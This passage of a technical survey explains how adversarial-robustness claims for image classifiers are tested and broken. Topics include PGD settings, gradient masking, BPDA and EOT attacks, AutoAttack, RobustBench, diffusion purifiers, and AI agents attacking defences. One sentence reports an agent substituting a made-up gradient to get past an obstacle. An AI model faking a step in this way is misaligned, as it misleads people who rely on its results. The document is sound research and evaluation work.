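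| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.28% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52% | 85.73% | 0.54% |

A test with cross-entropy alone would have made the third network look by far the most robust of the three, although it had almost no robustness. Both attacks use only first derivatives, so the result also rules out the strongest reading of the universal claim.

Croce and Hein traced the failure on the second network to rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight on the true class is its probability minus one, and the weight on each other class is that class's probability. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, all these weights are close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the image. Multiplying every score by a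 large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. When Croce and Hein divided the second network's scores by a constant, PGD on the cross-entropy loss gave a much more accurate result. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the scores directly, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more certain.

Step size usually has a smaller effect, but no single step size works best on every network. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left 44.93% accuracy with steps of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε. On a network that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019, it left 44.45%, 45.60% and 48.83% at the same settings. The second network therefore appears slightly less robust than the first with the smallest steps and slightly more robust with the other two, so the order of two networks can depend on the step size.

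Very large steps made the attack much stronger against some networks. The accuracy of a 2020 network by Zhang and Xu fell from 71.42% with steps of ε/4 to 62.52% with steps of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range. Croce and Hein think that training had made the gradients unreliable, so an attack that jumped around the allowed set, almost a random search, did better than one that followed the gradient. In the same paper, they proposed an attack that adjusts its own step size and made it part of AutoAttack.

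Extra steps and restarts have less effect once an attack is reasonably strong. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, using the strict count in which an image fails if any step of any restart fools the network. With five restarts, accuracy was 63.4% after 20 steps of 0.005 and 62.5% after 40 steps of 0.01. Increasing to 60 steps of 0.01 made no difference. Raising the number of restarts from two to 20 lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 62.3%, while repeating the same attack changed it by only about 0.05 points.

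A network's PGD accuracy depends on the attack's settings, which may matter to someone comparing networks from different papers. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* tested an earlier network, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, against two PGD attacks with essentially the same budget. The network had 56.6% accuracy under the attack used in the TRADES paper, which took 20 steps of size 0.003 from the unaltered image, and 55.3% under an attack with 40 steps of size 0.01 and five random starts.

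### PGD accuracy across budgets

Hummel and colleagues' full results for their undefended MNIST network show that the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy also depends on the budget. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of size 0.01 from a random start.

| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
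| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

The two attacks give similar accuracy at small budgets and at the largest, where even one step makes the network misclassify nearly every input. At budgets in between, FGSM overstates the network's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

At the larger budgets, the PGD steps are too few and too small to cover the allowed range. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.20. At a budget of 0.30, a mid-grey pixel that starts 0.30 below its original value would need 60 steps to reach 0.30 above it, whereas FGSM moves to the edge of the budget in one step. This limit made little difference here because the network's accuracy was already close to zero, but on a defended network the same settings could make PGD look weaker than it is. A step size that grows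 with the budget avoids the problem.

The choice of random start mattered much less. Over five seeds at a budget of 0.15, PGD accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%. Each figure comes from one start per image, so keeping the worst result per image across all five seeds would have given the same or lower accuracy.

### What happens during a long attack

Many evaluation guides recommend running PGD for a thousand steps rather than a few dozen. Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve adversarially robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4, starting from the unaltered image. After each step, they checked whether the attack had returned to an image it had already visited.

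PGD often got stuck in a cycle. With a fixed step size, its next step depends only on the current image, so once an image recurs, the attack repeats the same steps forever. This usually happens because the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the budget. Each step takes the image past the boundary, the projection puts it back, and the attack alternates between two points on the boundary, one on either side of the best point it could reach. Longer cycles also occurred, mostly on the smaller CIFAR images. All the observed cycles lay on the boundary, unlike the one in the worked example above.

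Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same PGD accuracy. It saved about 90% or more of the steps for eight of the twelve networks, and a little under half for two others. The last two rarely entered a cycle within 1,000 steps, so stopping early saved almost no steps.

On each of the twelve networks, half of the images that PGD fooled were misclassified within three steps. Some images take far longer, but a large number of steps is weak evidence of a strong attack. Doldo and colleagues measured 62.01% accuracy on the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* with one run of up to 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein had measured 61.86% on the same network with the same step size and half as many gradients, split into five runs of 100 steps. Doldo and colleagues also tried jumping to a new random point whenever a cycle appeared, which lowered accuracy by up to about a third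 of a percentage point.

They also claim that plain PGD often beats the attack with automatic step sizes, but this claim is less well supported. They report 69.35% accuracy for that attack on the same network, where Croce and Hein report 61.47%. The gap of nearly eight points suggests that the two groups ran the attack differently, which makes it hard to draw a conclusion about the two methods.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the course of an attack reveals more than its final result. Durgule trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST, and tested them using PGD with 20 steps and three random starts.

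| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Half PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Half PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks differ in PGD accuracy by about two points at a budget of 0.1 and by 60 points at 0.2. PGD accuracy at one budget can therefore be a very poor predictor of accuracy at the next larger budget, especially for a network trained at the smaller one.

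Durgule then recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 images per network. The curves for the two trained networks were similar, with final average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is. The comparison is not quite fair, because the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, while the 60-point difference comes from attacks at 0.2. Curves recorded at 0.2 would be a better test. Durgule considers the number of steps before the first error a clearer sign of robustness, but those counts were also taken at 0.1, so the same objection applies.

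At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust even though its gradients varied more from step to step, so steady gradients are not a substitute for measuring accuracy under attack.

### Settings to report with a PGD accuracy

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish every setting of an attack and how they chose it, because different settings can change success rates by orders of magnitude. They also note that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier studies. For somebody else to repeat a PGD figure, a report needs to give:

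- the norm, the budget and the scale of the pixel values, since 8 and 8/255 can mean the same budget
- the loss, and whether the attack aims at any wrong class or a particular one
- the number of steps, the step size, and any momentum or change of step size during the run
- the starting point, whether random or the original image, and the number of restarts
- the counting rule, meaning whether an image fails if any step fools the network or only the last one, and whether the worst restart counts for each image
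- the test images, the exact network and any processing of the image before it reaches the network
- how the researchers chose these settings, and on which network they tuned them.

The label "PGD-20", common in results tables, specifies only the number of steps. For the most robust network in Durgule's study, a usable entry would read: "68.24% of 10,000 test images classified correctly; ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1; untargeted attack on cross-entropy loss; 20 steps of size 0.05; three random starts, with the worst result kept for each image."

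## From 2018: high scores that failed under attacks designed for the defence

FGSM and PGD both follow the loss gradient, so gradient masking can give a defence a high score even though adversarial examples still exist. Training can cause masking by accident, as it did in the networks trained on one-step attacks that looked robust in 2016. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described defences that cause masking by design, identified three forms of masking, and built an attack for each.

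### Three ways to spoil a gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to a value of 0.68 does not alter the encoding, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. Yet raising the value by 0.03, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget, would add a seventh one.

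Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the class scores, but computes the gradient with a smooth function in place of any operation that lacks a useful one. For thermometer encoding, the substitute rises gradually where the real function jumps. Many other defences clean up an image and return something close to the original, so the attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and apply it to the original as if the cleaning did nothing. Each step is slightly off, so the attack often needs more of them. The smooth function must be used only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used it for the scores as well, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against another defence.

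Stochastic gradients come from defences that make a random choice each time they classify an image. One of them, by Xie and colleagues, resizes the image at random and adds a border of random width, which allows 12,528 combinations. A gradient computed on one combination is a poor guide to the others, so PGD can spend all its steps fooling a version of the defence that won't appear again. The remedy is to average the gradient over several random draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

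gradient used ≈ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Here g₁ to gₖ are the gradients from k separate draws. Effects specific to one draw tend to cancel, leaving a direction that works against most draws. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, each time on the previous output. The gradient of the whole chain is a product of the gradients of its stages. If each of 200 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻⁶⁰ of it remains, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If each stage doubles it, the result is too large to store. An attacker can use BPDA here too, or avoid computing a gradient through the repeated process by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

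### Nine defences from one conference

ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that claimed white-box robustness for a defence without proving it. Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on all nine defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, within the threat model stated in each defence's paper. The table compares claimed and corrected accuracy for three of the defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

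| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% of images it first got right | 0.0% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack through the whole defence but dismissed it as too difficult and too computationally intensive. Xie and colleagues called an attack over more of their random combinations "computationally impossible". Attacks using approximate gradients defeated both defences without the exact calculations that the designers had ruled out.

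The second row of the table shows that a weak attack can also harm training. Adversarial training alone, as Mądry and colleagues had done it, gave 47% accuracy in the same re-evaluation, and adding thermometer encoding reduced this to 30%. The designers had trained the combined network on images from their own attack, which was too weak to find the most harmful changes, so the network did not learn to resist them.

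The one attack that only partly succeeded was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image a generative model can produce. Some images the model can produce are themselves adversarial, and a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupted the attack and left accuracy at 55%. Athalye and colleagues did not treat this as real robustness, because it came from a flaw in the defence's implementation. They also counted among the seven a detector that its designers had not proposed as a defence, so a stricter count would be six of eight.

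Both defences without masking were forms of adversarial training. The second was much weaker than the network of Mądry and colleagues, with 15% accuracy at about half the budget, but its designers had claimed only 16%.

### Masking that comes from training

Some inflated scores can be corrected with an existing attack. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training when a network gives different class scores to an image and its attacked version. In 2018, two groups, led by Logan Engstrom and Marius Mosbach, showed that much of the reported robustness could disappear when PGD ran for more steps and from more starting points than in the original test.

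Researchers largely abandoned logit pairing, but a similar penalty survives in TRADES, which is still a common baseline. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, write its goal as:

minimise the average of [ loss on the clean image + β · the largest difference between f(x) and f(x + δ) ]

Here f is the network's vector of class probabilities, and β weights the second term, which does not use the true label. As with one-step adversarial training, a network can keep this term small either by becoming robust or by making the training attack fail.

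Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The two networks below differed only in the random seed.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Someone choosing between the two networks by clean and PGD accuracy would pick the second, although it is about half as robust as the first under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded against the second network far more often than PGD did. In seven of ten runs at these settings, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at least eight points. The frequency of this problem depends heavily on β, which was 3 here. Every run was unstable with β at 1, and at most one in ten was with β at 6. The problem therefore does not cast doubt on every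 TRADES result, but a PGD score alone is not enough to identify the affected runs.

To follow the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a measure of how much an attack has left undone. If g is the gradient at the attacked image x′, then for an ℓ∞ budget, ignoring the limits on pixel values, the measure is:

ε · ‖g‖₁ − g · (x′ − x)

The first term is the most that any allowed change could raise the loss if the loss were linear with gradient g. The second is how much the attack's own change would raise it under the same assumption. When the difference is close to zero, the attack has ended where the gradient offers no further gain. In the unstable run, the difference jumped suddenly while PGD accuracy barely moved. In some runs it later fell back, and the network recovered without intervention. Adding random noise to the training images whenever the difference rose too high could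 also help the network recover. This measure would miss a shattered gradient, though, because if g is zero, both terms are zero and the attack appears to have finished.

### Checks for a failing attack

Some of the failures of 2018 were visible in the defences' own results. Images built to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can also use images built on another network, so the 80% had to overstate the defence's robustness. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues built them into a longer checklist in 2019. The checks share the principle that more knowledge, more steps or a larger perturbation budget can never hurt an attacker who uses them well.

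An attack with many steps should therefore leave lower accuracy than an attack with one. If PGD leaves higher accuracy than FGSM, it has probably got stuck or is using a bad step size, and plotting the loss after each step should show where it goes wrong. The comparison is much less useful when the gradient is wrong from the start. If the gradient is zero everywhere, for example, neither attack changes the image and both give the same accuracy.

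White-box attacks should also beat black-box ones. This is a better test for masking because black-box attacks don't use the defended network's gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image, since an average can hide images that only the black-box attack fools. But black-box attacks can also fail, as some need more than 100,000 queries per image and the best of them work poorly against randomised defences. Even when the comparison exposes a problem, it doesn't measure how large the problem is. The 67% accuracy for thermometer encoding was still more than twice the 30% that remained under a proper attack.

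Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, because an attacker with no limit can always succeed. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is failing on images where success is certainly possible. Unlike most of the other checks, this one compares an attack with a known right answer, but that answer is known only for very large budgets. A weak attack can pass and still give a bad estimate at the budget that matters, as FGSM did on Hummel and colleagues' undefended MNIST network.

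Two other checks are easy to run. One is to try random changes, which should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. Random changes rarely find any in an image with thousands of values, so finding none is weak evidence of robustness. The other is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further, which would have raised doubts about logit pairing. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million. An attack can also stop making progress without finding an adversarial example, as PGD does when it alternates between two images that are not adversarial.

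Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass it. Researchers used the earlier list of five signs as a conclusive test anyway. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to using it this way on defences that inject random noise into a network. Such defences often owe their scores to masking, which can happen in ways the five signs do not cover.

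### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

The checklist's main recommendation is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence after its details are fixed. Hardly any defences had faced one in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline network. The team sent its results to the designers, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

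Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea and left out those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the whole field. They did, however, report every defence on their initial list, not only the ones they broke.

The earlier adaptive tests had gone wrong in several ways. Some designers reused an attack that had defeated an older defence, without considering what it would need to work against theirs. Others attacked every component of a complicated defence at once, although the defence depended on only one or two of them. The corrected attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Because they also needed no new techniques, Tramèr and colleagues considered the problem one of method.

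A common and less obvious mistake was to have the attack maximise the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence has a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attacker has to fool both. Let a and b be scores that are positive when the image fools the classifier and the detector respectively. An attack that maximises a + b ranks an image with a = 10 and b = −1 above one with a = 2 and b = 2, because 9 is more than 4. But the detector catches the first image, so only the second is a success. Extra steps can't help, because even a perfect search would return the first image. Maximising the smaller of a and b would select the second. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found many evaluations that used an inconsistent loss.

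To get past a detector, some attacks changed their target to the internal values that the network computes for an ordinary image of another class. They altered the attacked image until its internal values were similar. A detector that relies on those values then has little basis for telling the two images apart.

Gradient masking had not disappeared either. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image changes which values survive, so the class scores change erratically and the gradient is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. Against some of the thirteen, black-box attacks worked better than gradient-based ones, even for an attacker with full access to the network.

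### Diffusion purification

The most persistent dispute since then concerns purifiers based on diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. DiffPure, the defence proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it before passing the result to an ordinary classifier. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise. The process is random and runs the model dozens of times, so an attacker faces both stochastic gradients and vanishing or exploding ones. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies a further practical obstacle, the memory needed to compute a gradient through so many steps, and concludes that AutoAttack fails against such defences.

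BPDA works less well against diffusion purifiers than it did against the defences of 2018. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers by how much they alter clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return nearly the same image, so an attacker can treat them as making no change when computing gradients. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, so this approximation is too crude to be of much use.

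The DiffPure paper reported higher accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box attack, than under its adaptive white-box attack, and took this as direct evidence that masked gradients were not inflating its score. That inference was too strong, because black-box attacks handle randomised defences badly and both attacks may have been weak. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the usual test methods, and *ADBM* (2024) found the adaptive tests of DiffPure still insufficient. ADBM's own attack was ordinary PGD with the full gradient, many steps and many random draws.

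According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and had judged the defence on a single random run per image. When they corrected both mistakes, the defence's robustness collapsed, even in versions that take a majority vote over several runs.

They also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which are hard for a purifier to separate from the image itself. In the tests reported in *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. This shows that the defence fails under another threat model, but it does not correct the score at 8/255, because the attack limits a measure of perceptual difference rather than ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. *TARO* proposes a new diffusion-based defence that kept 90.1% accuracy under the same attack. That result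 should be read with caution, because several of the thirteen defences of 2020 had also withstood an attack built to defeat their predecessors.

### Whether AI agents can do the attacking

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, consider robustness to small image changes largely unsolved after a decade of work, and expect evaluation to get worse as research moves to language models. An image classifier's mistakes are easy to recognise by comparing its answers with the labels, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which an attack may also fool. Attackers usually have no fixed limit on what they may change, and companies update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument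 that the newer problems are messy because they are real, while the small-change problem was always a toy, but they think researchers who can't make progress on a precisely defined problem have little hope with a vague one.

A computer can check whether an attack on an image defence worked. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether AI agents can do the work of the 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 suitable defences with public code, and got 46 of them to run. Some papers had several implementations, so there were 51 implementations in all. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

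The agents worked through four stages. The best agent in the first round of tests, which used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to classify an image in the required form and obtained a gradient from 22. FGSM worked against 13 and PGD against 11, so most failures came before the agent could run an attack. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that it didn't contain. No agent found the right repair when its gradient pointed in no useful direction. In one case, an agent replaced an awkward operation with a made-up gradient that just added up the pixel values.

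The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), appeared in July 2025 with higher scores. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Performance on the tidy course problems poorly predicted performance on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the course problems but very differently on real code. The share of defences broken also doesn't measure how many published claims were refuted, because some implementations were simplified or not tuned as the defences' designers intended. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper made little difference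 in the first round.

These scores come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that, in work on language models, agents with a library of known attacks designed new white-box attacks that clearly outperformed more than 30 existing methods. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", meaning that no single strategy works against every defence. An agent automates attacks differently, by reading the code and changing its strategy, and by 2025 agents were already breaking about a third of real defences.

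### Comparing scores from different attackers

Scores from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because an attack's strength depends on the skill and effort of whoever designs it. Suppose specialists spend a month attacking defence A and reduce its accuracy to 45%, while the designers of defence B spend an afternoon attacking their own work and report 50%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but B's robust accuracy could be 10%, and B might rank above A only because its test was weaker.

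Carlini and colleagues recommend running every attack on both defences and keeping the worst result for each image. This removes the unfairness when the attacks apply to both. It helps less when the specialists built their attack around a component that only A has, because B still has no attack designed for it. Publishing code and trained networks makes it easier for others to design one. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

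Such work is also scarce, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated older defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A recent defence may therefore lead a results table partly because no outsider has yet tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to compare new defences with the corrected scores of old ones. This is fairer to the reader, but it widens the gap in scores between defences that skilled attackers have tested and those they have not. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack gives every defence the same test but adapts to none of them. A proof of robustness does not depend on the attacker's skill.

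## From 2020: AutoAttack and public leaderboards

The designers of a defence often choose the settings of the attacks used to test it. Croce and Hein wanted a test that left the evaluator nothing to choose, so in 2020 they published AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with the same settings for every network, dataset and norm. They presented it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

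### Auto-PGD's step size

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
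- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving its step size, the attack resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Each move also adds a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

With this rule, the PGD run in the earlier worked example would no longer alternate forever between δ = 0 and δ = 0.75. Only half of its steps raise the loss, so at the first checkpoint the step size falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The attack resumes from the better point, 0.75, where the margin is 0.1. If we ignore the carry-over, the next step lands on 0.375, where the margin is −0.125 and the classifier is wrong.

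Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD on 43 networks with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without the carry-over. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best single version of PGD. The gain is small, but the evaluator no longer has to find out which version is best.

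### A loss that ignores rescaling

A better step size does not help when very large class scores, also called logits, have rounded the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The Carlini–Wagner loss is less fragile, but it still grows with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(true class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

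Suppose the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the true class has the score of 5. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, and the loss's gradient with respect to the image is also unchanged. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the loss nor the gradient.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did no better than PGD against the network by Pang and colleagues that had withstood PGD with that loss, leaving its accuracy at 89.48%. With the DLR loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00%. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, running once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image and trying to raise that class's score above the true class's. The denominator of the targeted loss subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores from the highest score, because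 with the original denominator the loss would be constant whenever the target ranked third.

### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat near the current image, moves towards it, and repeats. AutoAttack again uses nine target classes. An untargeted version would need gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

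Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the network for its new scores, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search is limited to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack take 100 steps per run. The suite runs its four attacks in a fixed order, trying each one only on the images where all earlier attacks failed, so an image counts as correct only if all four fail on it.

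### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of 49 deterministic networks, 48 scored lower than their designers had reported, 13 by more than ten percentage points and eight by more than 30. The exception was a network whose designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results, at or very near a budget of 8/255.

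| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, 2019 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Jacobian regularisation, 2020 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

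Bilateral adversarial training lost half of its reported accuracy, and k-winners-take-all lost almost two thirds. No single attack would have been enough for all four networks. FAB was the strongest against the second but found no adversarial examples for the fourth, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%. The DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable. Across all 49 networks, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one network.

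The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which put it ahead of several newer defences with higher reported accuracy. Randomised defences needed a modified suite that averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB. All nine randomised results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than ten percentage points.

A plain PGD score can still be far too high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same kind of network on CIFAR-10.

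### RobustBench and its entry rules

With a fixed test, researchers could rank defences from different papers. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack in 2020. It has separate tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes and ordinary image corruption such as noise. Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the organisers test themselves. They may temporarily list a network using its designers' own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

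They also restrict the kinds of network that can enter:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. Otherwise the suite would depend on gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or on approximations tailored to each defence.
- The network must give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and if a prediction varies between runs, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
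- The network must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but prefer testing some defences reliably to testing all of them unreliably. They promise to lift the restrictions if somebody finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

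On the project's website, RobustBench's makers also defend the use of a standard score. They describe adaptive evaluations as "very time-consuming" and write that they "cannot be standardized by definition". They argue that one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without them if the networks meet the restrictions. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to attack the listed defences, and too few did. RobustBench's makers still see adaptive attacks as complementary, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for a network beside its AutoAttack score.

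AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this change. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which suggested masked gradients. Restarting Square Attack 30 times brought accuracy down from 18.50% to 7.40%.

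*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for covering only robust networks, so readers cannot see how much a defence reduced clean accuracy. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table does include one ordinary network, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its architecture is smaller than those of the leading entries.

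### The CIFAR-10 record since 2020

The table tracks the highest scores on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each network's score is the lowest accuracy known for it. The first row shows the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Year | Main change | Clean | Best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
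| October 2020 | Much larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | New ways of varying the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | The same, with a revised network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

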